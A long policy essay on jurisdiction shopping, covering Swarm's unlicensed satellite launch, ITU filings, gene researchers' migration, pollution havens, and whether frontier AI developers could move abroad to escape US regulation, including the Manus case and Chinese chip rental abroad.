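Antrix, the commercial arm of the Indian space agency, had no legal duty to check that its foreign customers followed their own governments' rules. It said that its contracts made the customer responsible for all permits. Antrix had signed the contract for the SpaceBEEs with Spaceflight, which was acting on Swarm's behalf. Spaceflight told satellite developers that they were responsible for their own licences. Its president, Curt Blake, told SpaceNews, "I always assumed that people wouldn't launch something if they couldn't".

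The responsibility thus passed down the chain to Swarm, which knew about the refusal and had the most to gain by keeping quiet. The rule was binding, applied abroad and carried penalties, but it failed because nobody who handled the satellites had to see a licence before launch.

The companies began to fill this gap within months:

- Antrix asked its American clients to check with the FCC before exporting satellites to India.
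- Spaceflight told customers when it would pull an unlicensed satellite. Blake said that it probably wouldn't load one into its ejecting device, about 30 days before launch, and that "without question" it wouldn't put one on the rocket, according to GeekWire (2018).
- Rocket Lab, the company due to launch Swarm's next satellites, said it would not fly spacecraft that lacked the relevant approvals.

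Spaceflight soon had to apply its policy on a SpaceX launch in December 2018 that carried 64 small satellites. One customer couldn't show that it had an adequate licence, so Spaceflight sealed that customer's satellite inside its dispenser and launched it with the others without releasing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018).

In April 2018 the FCC warned launch companies that they might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from a rocket, even if doing so disrupted the launch for other customers, SpaceNews reports. It also required Swarm to report on every planned launch for three years. If Swarm lacked a licence at any stage, it had to tell its launch companies and have its satellites withdrawn, according to GeekWire.

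Checking an American satellite before it launches on a foreign rocket therefore falls mostly to brokers and launch companies. They have good reason to check, because American customers provide much of their business and a second scandal could bring tighter rules. A rocket company with few American customers has less reason. Braun and Sims suggested that the United States consider requiring approval before a satellite leaves the country for a foreign launch. American officials could then check the satellite while they could still physically hold it, without relying on an Indian company's cooperation.

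### Why the FCC could still reach Swarm

The FCC couldn't recall the SpaceBEEs, but it had legal power over their owner. Swarm was a Delaware company based in Menlo Park, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018). It also ran its satellites from the United States. A later Swarm filing lists ground stations in Los Altos, California, and Buford, Georgia. *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (Henry, 2018) reports that the company had used stations in Georgia to communicate with the satellites for more than a week without permission. The FCC could have acted against that radio use even if a foreign company had owned the satellites, because the stations were in the United States.

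Swarm's need for more licences probably mattered most. Its four experimental satellites were worth little without the rest of the network, and the FCC, which it had just defied, would have to grant every later American licence. When the FCC set the second approval aside, Swarm lost its place on a Rocket Lab flight that April. Planktos, by contrast, could at least hope to finish its iron voyage without needing anything more from the regulator it had avoided.

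In December 2018 Swarm admitted the violations and agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. One FCC commissioner wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that the penalty was "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior", but he expected that the bad press would be.

By then the FCC had licensed three larger satellites for Swarm, and both the US military and LeoLabs, a private tracking company, were tracking the original four without trouble. Swarm seems to have been right that they were trackable. That does little to justify the launch, because the operators whose satellites were at risk had no say in whether to rely on Swarm's judgement.

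### Filing through a small state

Some satellite companies deliberately choose a regulator early in a project. In its April 2018 warning, the FCC acknowledged that operators commonly consider other jurisdictions at that stage, but it told launch companies to be careful with a customer who starts looking for "an alternative regulatory home" shortly before launch.

Companies have this choice because only governments can file for radio frequencies and orbital positions with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates their use. Filing is cheap, and an earlier filing generally has priority over a later one. A company can therefore look for a government willing to file for it, much as a shipowner looks for a convenient country in which to register a ship.

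In the late 1980s, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. An American satellite entrepreneur living in Tonga had suggested the idea. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran much of the world's satellite communications, accused Tonga of speculating, and Tonga settled for about half a dozen positions. A company called Tongasat then leased positions to foreign operators.

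Those operators chose Tonga mainly because it was at the front of the queue, which is a little different from looking for a lenient regulator. The ITU's rules allowed Tonga to claim positions it had no plans to fill itself, so the gap was more in those rules than in Tongan law.

Rwanda made a far larger filing in 2021, for more than 300,000 satellites in low orbit, when fewer than 10,000 working satellites were in space. E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler, was behind the plan. Koplow (2024), in *Large Constellations of Small Satellites*, links the sudden growth of such networks to steep falls in the cost of building, launching and operating satellites. Even so, few people expected anyone to launch 300,000, and ITU rules require operators to put their satellites into use by set deadlines or lose their claims.

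It is hard to say whether E-Space picked Rwanda for weak supervision. Wyler had run a telecommunications company there in the 2000s, so he had contacts as well as a possible legal motive. Either way, E-Space chose its sponsor deliberately, years before any large launch, whereas Swarm had named its Indian rocket in an application to its own regulator.

Such a company would still have to follow American rules if it filed through Rwanda but wanted American customers. The FCC applies its debris rules to foreign operators that seek access to the US market, as it explained in *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*. Supervision of an operator that served only countries without such rules would depend much more on Rwanda, whose government had only just set up a space agency when it filed.

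## Do actors choose places for their weak rules?

Jurisdiction shopping seems to describe John Zhang's case better than Swarm's, though critics could apply the term to both. Zhang moved a routine procedure, the transfer of an embryo to his patient, to Mexico, where he said there were no rules. Swarm launched its satellites from India, but it had named an Indian rocket as its launcher eight months before the US refused it a licence.

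An actor wasn't shopping for a jurisdiction if it would probably have gone to the same place under uniform rules. This holds even if weak rules helped the project.

| Actor | Home state | Place of action | Kind of gap | Evidence that it chose the place for its rules | State that could still reach it | Same place under equal rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planktos (planned, 2007) | United States | High seas near the Galápagos, on a foreign-flagged ship | US permit rule did not cover foreign ships leaving foreign ports | Good for the flag, weaker for the port, very weak for the site | The flag state; the United States, but only with a new law | Site: yes. Flag: no |
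| Haida company (2012) | Canada | Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, probably high seas | No check before the voyage; unclear whether the dumping ban applied | Hardly any | Canada | Yes |
| Make Sunsets' founder (2022) | United States | Baja California, Mexico | No specific rule | Weak | Mexico while he was there; the United States, but only with a new law | Probably |
| Zhang (2015) | United States | Laboratory in New York, clinic in Mexico | US rule did not clearly cover the Mexican step; nobody checked a disputed Mexican rule | Strong, including his own words | United States | Almost certainly not |
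| He (2018) | China | China | Non-binding ban on the edit; checks that he deceived | Hardly any | China | Yes |
| Swarm (2018) | United States | Launch from India | Binding US rule that nobody checked before launch | Very weak | United States | Yes |

The term "jurisdiction shopping" fits Zhang best, because he could have done the transfer in New York if the rules had been the same there. It also fits Planktos's choice of flag, because the company reportedly offered to register its ship abroad in response to an official warning, whereas shipowners often do so to save money. Planktos would probably have gone to the same stretch of ocean whatever the rules were.

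The term "jurisdiction shopping" doesn't fit the other four. The Haida company and He Jiankui worked from their home countries, Swarm booked a popular rocket, and Luke Iseman already had a camper in Baja California.

Make Sunsets' later move from Mexico to Nevada looks more like jurisdiction shopping, though Iseman was probably avoiding a hostile government more than a written rule. Nevada's law was arguably stricter, because the company had to report its flights there.

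The test addresses why an actor chose a place, so it doesn't show whether weak rules affected what the actor did there. If Mexico had required a permit to release sulfur dioxide and had sent inspectors, Iseman might still have spent his usual months in Baja, but without launching any balloons.

The answer affects what a government should fix. If Mexico had applied the American rules on embryos, Zhang would have had no reason to use a clinic there. Matching rules abroad would have done very little to stop Swarm, the Haida company or He, because their home states already had rules on what they did, however weak or unclear, and didn't apply them in time.

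### Gene researchers before and after CRISPR

Six well-known cases can't show how often people move for weaker rules. In an October 2024 working paper, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tried to measure this among gene researchers.

They collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 and used the employers listed on them to work out where each author worked. They counted a move when a researcher's next paper came from another country. In 2005, for example, twelve researchers moved from Japan to the United Kingdom, ten moved the other way, and 737 stayed in the United Kingdom. Of the 262,377 employment records in the data, 27% are international moves.

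O'Brien-Udry and Pratt then scored the gene-editing rules of 39 countries by combining three published surveys of national policy. The scores run from −2.1 to 3.3, with higher scores for stricter rules. Germany counts as strict, while China, Ireland and the United States count as permissive.

CRISPR gene editing arrived in 2012, and by 2019 it had cut the cost of designing a gene-editing template from about $1,000 to $65. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expected that competition to use it would make permissive countries more attractive. Their February 2022 draft emphasized the falling cost more, since it lets more people take part and leaves them freer to move.

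In simplified form, their model of the yearly number of moves from one country to another is

moves = *a* × *D* + *b* × *C* + *c* × *D* × *C* + controls.

*D* is the destination's strictness score minus the origin's. *C* is 1 from 2012 onwards and 0 before. The controls include national income, research spending, patents and the number of leading universities. The important coefficient is *c*, which measures how much the effect of strictness changed once CRISPR was available.

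With the controls included, *c* was −0.034. One extra point of strictness therefore cost a destination about 0.03 researchers a year from each other country, or one researcher every thirty years or so. The losses add up because there are many pairs of countries. O’Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany lost about 31 gene-editing researchers to forum shopping between 2012 and 2019. A rough calculation shows how such a figure can arise. Over eight years and 38 other countries, each point of strictness costs

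0.034 × 38 × 8 ≈ 10 researchers,

so a loss of 31 would fit a country about three points stricter than the average of the others.

Thirty-one people in eight years is about four a year, which would be roughly half of one percent of a research community the size of Britain's in 2005. This would be a barely noticeable loss of talent for Germany, and most researchers who changed countries must have had other reasons, such as a better job or a partner's career.

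The estimate also describes a change rather than a preference. In the model with controls, *a*, the effect of strictness before 2012, was +0.038. Adding *a* and *c* gives an effect after 2012 of about +0.004, which is practically zero. On these figures, strict countries were slightly more attractive before CRISPR and lost that advantage afterwards. In the simplest model, *a* was −0.010 and *c* was −0.025, so researchers seemed to avoid strict countries after 2012. *a* was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either model. The evidence for a shift towards permissive countries is therefore stronger than the evidence that researchers ended up preferring them, and even the shift is only just significant at the usual 5% level.

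### What else could explain the moves?

Permissive countries may have attracted researchers for reasons unrelated to their rules. As a placebo test, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt repeated the comparison with researchers in mental health and eating disorders. Gene-editing rules don't affect that field, so its researchers should have moved to permissive countries after 2012 only if those countries had become better for scientists in general. The test showed no significant change.

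That is somewhat reassuring, but the test was not very precise. The placebo estimate with controls was −0.006 (standard error about 0.015), and its 95% confidence interval of about −0.035 to +0.023 just includes the effect for gene researchers. The test also can't rule out causes specific to biology. If China had spent heavily on gene-editing laboratories after 2012, gene researchers would have moved there for the money, but eating-disorder researchers would not. The model controls for a country's total research spending but not for its spending on gene editing.

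The data have other weaknesses. Each country seems to get a single score for the whole period, based on surveys published between 2014 and 2020, although some changed their rules during that time. The main analysis includes only people who had published before CRISPR arrived, so it leaves out younger researchers, who may be the most willing to move. O’Brien-Udry and Pratt dropped very common names, but two people who share a less common one could still look like a single researcher who keeps changing countries. This may partly explain why the share of international moves is so high.

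Strict countries also had fewer patent applications and clinical trials in the field after 2012. Each point of strictness was associated with about 180 fewer patent applications a year, a statistically strong result, but the result for trials was only marginally significant. Researchers in strict countries did not significantly increase their work with foreign co-authors, which would have been another way to avoid the rules.

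These numbers don't measure what researchers did after moving. A German biologist who takes a job in Boston may never do anything there that German law forbids.

South Korea gives more direct evidence of motive. In 2004 Woo Suk Hwang, then the country's most celebrated cloning researcher, told the *New York Times* that if the government refused to license his work, "we will move". He named Singapore, mainland China and perhaps Great Britain as places to go. Britain licenses embryo research and supervises it closely, so Hwang was looking for permission, not necessarily a lack of oversight.

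He never had to carry out the threat. In 2005 reports emerged that he had fabricated findings and coerced junior colleagues into donating eggs, and the government tightened its rules. Other Korean scientists then took their work abroad. One group made cloned human embryos in Los Angeles with eggs from American donors. This case fits the test well because Korea had banned egg donation for research. Another group repaired genes in embryos in Oregon, and one laboratory worked with researchers in Iran on embryos left over from fertility clinics. After heavy lobbying, Korea loosened its rules on gene therapy research in 2019.

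### A scandal abroad can cost support at home

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt say Hwang's fraud damaged support for related research both in Korea and in other countries. They tested this kind of spillover in an online survey in July 2020. They describe a sample of 1,075 Americans who had passed an attention check, but their table of estimates covers nearly 1,200.

Everyone read a short introduction to gene editing. A control group read nothing else. The others also read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to breast and prostate cancer from a group of babies. Different participants read versions set in the United States, the United Kingdom or China. Everyone then rated four statements about gene editing in the United States from 0 to 10.

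| Statement | US scandal | UK scandal | Chinese scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should fund the research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| Patients should have access to treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 (marginal) | −0.82 |
| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| Research needs stricter regulation | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

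The foreign scandals lowered support for American research about as much as the domestic one did. The Chinese story had the largest effects, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Demand for regulation may have stayed the same because most participants already wanted strict rules.

The drops are modest, and the survey measured them minutes after people had read the story. But a similar shift followed a real event, He Jiankui's announcement. In a sample of about 50,000 English-language tweets about CRISPR, the tone became more negative after the announcement in every country with enough tweets to analyse, a group that did not include China. The sample ends in January 2019, about two months later, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

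If people do react this way, a government that loosens its rules to attract researchers keeps the investment but shares the damage from any scandal with everyone else. It then has less reason to be careful than if it bore all the damage itself.

It is less clear whether permissive countries produce more scandals. O’Brien-Udry and Pratt found that stricter countries had fewer retracted gene-editing papers. But the United States and China have permissive rules and publish a great deal, so they would have more retractions even if each paper was no more likely to be retracted. When O’Brien-Udry and Pratt looked at the share of papers retracted, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

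### Do factories move to escape environmental rules?

Economists have studied a similar question about factories for decades. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, companies respond to strict environmental rules by moving dirty production to countries with laxer ones.

The best recent review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers 64 studies of markets in which companies trade permits to emit greenhouse gases. Such a market causes carbon leakage if it raises emissions elsewhere. Economic models predict an average leakage rate of about 27%, meaning that emissions elsewhere rise by about 27 tonnes for every 100 tonnes a country cuts. The predictions range from −8% to 90%, so the average deserves little confidence.

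The review also covers studies of what companies actually did, which found that some investment moved away from the European Union's carbon market and China's pilot markets, but had mixed results on trade in goods. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, point out that carbon prices used to be low and that the EU's free permits may have protected the producers most exposed to foreign competition. Companies that paid little for their emissions had little reason to leave, so past results may not hold at higher prices.

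Two recent studies of foreign investment, which look beyond carbon markets, seem to disagree. *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examined 79,696 manufacturing projects between 2003 and 2018 and found no consistent effect of environmental rules overall. *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025) used data on more than 100 countries over a similar period and found that weaker rules were associated with more foreign investment.

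Carril-Caccia and colleagues measured the strictness of environmental rules with a survey of business executives, while Chiappini and Gerard counted climate laws and treaties and compared each country's emissions with what its mix of industries would predict. Both studies found more signs of pollution havens in poorer host countries. In the working paper, stricter rules in rich countries were associated with more investment by polluting industries in low- and middle-income countries.

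Chiappini and Gerard also found that investors responded more to the rules on paper than to enforcement. This is surprising if companies mainly care about whether anyone will catch them. One explanation is that a company planning a factory can read a statute but has to guess how inspectors will behave. Another is that a country's emissions are a crude measure of enforcement.

The effect can be much larger when moving is easy. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* describes an American study of industries that cause ozone pollution. Counties that had failed the federal ozone standard, and therefore faced stricter rules, got 26–45% fewer new plants. This shift increased ozone in places that had previously had little.

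The same review describes a study of American pulp and paper companies, in which those with the worst compliance records were the most likely to avoid states with strict rules. An industry-wide average can hide this pattern. If the companies least willing to follow rules are also the ones that move, a permissive place will attract more trouble than one would expect from the number of arrivals.

How easily an industry can move seems to explain much of the mixed evidence. In *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (ProMarket, 2026), a summary of their research, Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor note that infrastructure and local demand tie cement and steel plants to their sites. They looked at South Asia's trade with rich countries, which seemed a likely place to find pollution havens, and found only weak signs of them. Frozen embryos and weather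 balloons are far easier to move than a steelworks, so the evidence on factories probably understates how readily an embryo clinic or a balloon company could leave.

### When strict rules attract companies or spread

Carril-Caccia and colleagues found that companies in clean industries often chose places with relatively strict rules when building new plants abroad, especially among rich countries. These companies may value a good environmental reputation, or take strict rules as a sign of a stable and competent government.

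Strict markets can also raise standards elsewhere. Making one product for everybody is often cheaper than making separate versions for strict and lax markets. California's limits on car exhaust are the textbook example. Carmakers couldn't give up such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits, and other states later adopted the same rules.

This works only on a company that needs something from the strict market. California can test a car before anyone sells it there. A state that disapproves of iron fertilization has no product to test, although it could stop its companies from buying the carbon credits. Planktos and Make Sunsets depended on such buyers, and Swarm needed American licences for its later satellites. Zhang's patient came to him from Jordan for a treatment that few other doctors would offer, so a strict market had much less influence over her.

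According to IZA World of Labor, competing governments are more likely to weaken their rules when harm spreads widely, because much of it falls on people elsewhere. When harm stays local, residents object and the rules may become stricter. Governments should therefore be tempted to regulate the release of sulfur into the stratosphere loosely, since the host country bears only a small part of any harm. But Mexico announced a ban after two tiny releases, evidently partly because of sovereignty and bad publicity.

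### The cases nobody hears about

Most of the six cases became public because the people involved talked about them, and the Swarm case did because hobbyists recognized its satellites. Someone who fertilized a patch of ocean from a foreign ship and told nobody might never appear in a table like the one above.

This could bias the table either way. Secretive actors may take more care to find a lax country, in which case jurisdiction shopping is more common than the known cases suggest. But a foreign launch with a missing permit makes a better news story than a violation at home, so reporters may cover too many cases that look like shopping. Motives are also hard to establish, because few people are as candid as Zhang and a company with good legal advice is likely to give an innocuous reason for going abroad.

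Actors who gave up because of a rule are even harder to find. Suppose 100 companies consider releasing iron into the ocean without a permit. Ninety read the statute and drop the idea, six use a foreign ship and port, and four sail from home and break the law. Anyone who later collects the known cases will find only the ten companies that released iron, 60% of which went abroad. The rule will look useless, although it stopped 90% of the original group and only 6% went abroad.

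O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's data avoid part of this problem because they include researchers who didn't move. But a researcher who stays in Germany and abandons an embryo project looks the same in the data as one who never wanted to edit embryos, so the data can't measure how much research strict rules prevented.

Jurisdiction shopping can be a serious problem even if weak rules have a small average effect on where people work. If only one in 10,000 gene researchers would move abroad to do something their own country forbids, a field of 100,000 would still contain ten such people. Only one of them needs to find a country that allows the work. When many countries decide independently, at least one is likely to allow it, even if each would probably refuse.

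## Could a frontier AI developer move abroad to escape regulation?

John Zhang got around a US rule by sending a frozen embryo to Mexico. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, would have to move far more. It needs compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres, and the largest American developers probably get most of theirs inside the United States.

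*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a company that moves abroad to escape US government control. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. It would also have to replace its contracts with American cloud companies, which own many of the data centres that developers use.

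| What has to move | What it depends on | How hard it is to take abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and a great deal of electricity | Very hard, because shipping them abroad is an export |
| Data-centre contracts | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Easy to keep, but the supplier stays under US law |
| Staff | Visas, pay and willingness to go | Easy for individuals, hard to do unnoticed for a whole company |
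| Money | US investors, and banks that need access to dollars | Hard if the president freezes it |
| Model weights | Somewhere to store and run them | Technically very easy |

A frontier AI developer could copy its most valuable product, its model weights, abroad in an afternoon, but it would still need an enormous number of chips there to serve its customers and train a successor. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

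### How the US government could stop a departure

Redwood Research argues that the president could block a move without asking Congress. An export control is a law that requires permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, and US export regulations already cover advanced AI chips. A company that shipped its own chips to a new data centre in Canada would be exporting them, even without a sale. The government could require a licence and refuse it.

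The president's other main power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly have to deal with foreign banks, landlords or data centres, so the act could apply even if the company exported no chips. Violating either law can lead to prison.

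A secret departure looks hopeless. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan, and any American bank, cloud company or shipping firm that helped would also break the law. The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would lose its US investors, and any foreign bank that does business in the United States would avoid it. The US government could also threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company.

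All of this depends on the president wanting to keep the company. Redwood Research thinks the political will already exists, and compares the likely shock of a departure to that of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. But the same government has relaxed some of its export controls on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. In a January rule, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began judging applications that meet certain conditions case by case.

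Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn profits for American companies and that the government can stop the sales later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. This is a good answer for a sudden departure, but it works less well for a gradual one, in which a developer puts each new data centre abroad and each of them is also a sale for Nvidia. A Biden administration rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States would have limited such a drift, but the government has since rescinded it.

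### What the statutes leave open

The emergency powers act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. A San Francisco company that dislikes American law doesn't fit that description well, but Redwood Research expects the government to argue that the threat is frontier AI outside US control. Courts have rarely questioned a president's declaration of an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but that ruling probably wouldn't help a departing company much, because tariffs are taxes and the act was written for blocking transactions.

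The act's exemption for "information or informational materials" is a bigger problem. Since 1988 it has barred the president from using the act to stop their export, and a later amendment made clear that it applies regardless of format. In 2020 two federal courts blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because the app's users share such materials. Nobody has tested whether the exemption covers model weights. A company could argue that it does, because weights are a file of numbers and the statute expressly lists CD-ROMs. The government could reply that a model is a working tool rather than something people read or watch. Redwood Research says the president could use the act to block a transfer of weights, but it does not discuss the exemption.

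The exemption does not protect certain material that export-control law already restricts, so it matters whether such a control covers model weights. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS then told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

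No export control specifically on frontier model weights therefore seems to be in force, and Redwood Research's claim that moving the intellectual property "would be illegal" is too strong. BIS could restore the control quickly, since it can put an interim rule into effect before taking comments. But copying the weights takes hours, so if the government acted only after a company announced its departure, it might be too late to stop the weights from leaving, though it could still stop the chips.

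The law does even less to stop staff from leaving. The emergency powers act exempts ordinary travel, and Redwood Research accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the developers that stayed.

### Could the company leave and rent its chips?

A developer can rent chips instead of owning them, so it could move its headquarters to London and keep using data centres in the United States without exporting any hardware. But the US government could still order the American companies renting out those data centres to cut it off.

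It is less clear which law such an order would rest on. A US rule on renting chips remotely took effect in November 2026, but it covers customers headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, not in Britain or France. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. The agency had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it assumed the existing statute wasn't enough.

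The emergency powers act looks like the better tool here. When an American company rents computing power from Amazon, the transaction is domestic. If the developer moved its headquarters abroad, a foreign national would have an interest in the contract, which would meet one of the legal conditions for the president to block the developer's access to compute.

Renting outside the United States would put the developer further from the US government, but it would still have trouble getting new chips. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, so an American developer can expand in Singapore fairly easily, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

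### Why Europe can't simply attract a laboratory

In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he would declare the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. Some Europeans suggested the company should move to Europe. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* explains why it couldn't, mostly for commercial reasons that would apply even if the US government did nothing to stop it.

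Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single project. All the public AI computing centres of EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 accelerators combined, or about one for every 18 of Anthropic's. The ratio is only a rough guide because the chips differ in speed. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. Leicht adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI, and that a move would have meant reassuring investors again and listing on a smaller exchange.

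He thinks even a symbolic offer would have been a mistake. Since the US government knew Anthropic couldn't leave, the offer would have given the company no leverage, and Anthropic would have had to reject it publicly to avoid further retaliation.

Leicht and Redwood Research both assume that the company wants to stay at the frontier. A developer willing to fall behind would have more freedom to move, and Redwood Research makes an exception for one already extremely far ahead. Leicht's figures will also become outdated, because Europe could eventually build the data centres it lacks.

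Redwood Research expects the United States to resist a move even to an ally. It notes that the government has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. Leicht therefore proposes that allied democracies try to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business, in close contact with Washington. These countries could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, quick permits for data centres and lower taxes. They would also let developers train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as in the United States.

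The last of these offers is an example of the competition between governments that O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expected in gene editing. But a developer that accepted it would come under the control of more governments. Leicht wants host countries to be able to shut down a data centre if its owner breaks a contract to supply them with AI.

### Threats to leave

Redwood Research says that AI companies have threatened to leave in order to prevent regulation, though a company shouldn't gain much from such a threat if it can't leave. OpenAI made the best-known threats, none of which involved leaving the United States.

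In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act and would "cease operating" there if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. He had threatened to withdraw a product from a market, which is much easier than moving a company. OpenAI went on to open offices in Dublin and Paris, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It had also opposed treating all general-purpose AI systems as high-risk and succeeded, probably more through ordinary lobbying than because of Altman's threat.

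In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

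The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The next month, California's attorney general decided not to oppose the restructuring and listed a commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had obtained. Altman wrote that he had told the attorney general he would not threaten to leave. Whether or not anyone made a threat, OpenAI's presence in the state evidently mattered in the negotiations.

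A developer's threat to leave a state is much more believable than a threat to leave the United States, because Redwood Research's argument doesn't apply to a move within the country. A developer needs no export licence to move from San Francisco to Texas, and a president who disliked California's rules might welcome the move.

### Manus moved to Singapore

Manus, a start-up that sells an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, left China. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction*, engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version. A related company in Singapore followed around 2023, and in spring 2025 the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. By the middle of that year, Manus had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. In December it announced that it was joining Meta.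 Press reports put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, describes this in *The Meta-Manus deal* as a common pattern among Chinese start-ups, which go abroad for capital and for looser rules on exports, data and investment. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, uses the nickname "Singapore-washing" and says founders hoped it would keep both Beijing and Washington from interfering. Manus was therefore probably jurisdiction shopping, at least in part, but the rules it had reason to avoid concerned investment and technology transfer, not AI safety.

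In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with laws on export control, data transfer and other matters. In March the authorities restricted two co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Chambers, relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, says the two were advised not to leave but were not under a formal exit ban. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

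China's investment law covers foreign investment made in the country "directly or indirectly", which could include Meta's purchase of Manus, formally a Singaporean company. Chambers suggests that the regulators treated Manus as a single project that had begun in China and continued in Singapore, so that Meta was investing indirectly in a Chinese project. Zhou similarly thinks they looked at where the technology, staff and data came from. Both explanations are informed guesses, because the decision gave no reasons and the parties could not appeal.

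China couldn't enforce the order in Singapore, but it had other leverage. The founders were apparently in China when officials told them to stay, some original investors were Chinese, and Meta sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies. It is hard to tell which mattered most.

The parties complied. In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By August Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). On 8 October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million and resumed independent operations, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars.

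Beijing's order undid the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore. Manus had 105 employees by December 2025 and sold an AI agent instead of training frontier models, so it could relocate within months. Its Chinese origins became a serious problem only when it tried to sell itself to an American company. A US developer that moved abroad might likewise be free to open an office but need the US government's consent to sell itself, raise money or buy chips.

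### Chinese developers and chips in third countries

Chinese developers have found it easier to use chips abroad than to move their companies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of such chips. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It was unclear whether this covered renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared to be free to rent them by the hour.

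The *Wall Street Journal* reported two cases in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips. In the other, a Shanghai company called INF Tech gained access to roughly 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Neither arrangement clearly broke US law as officials then explained it.

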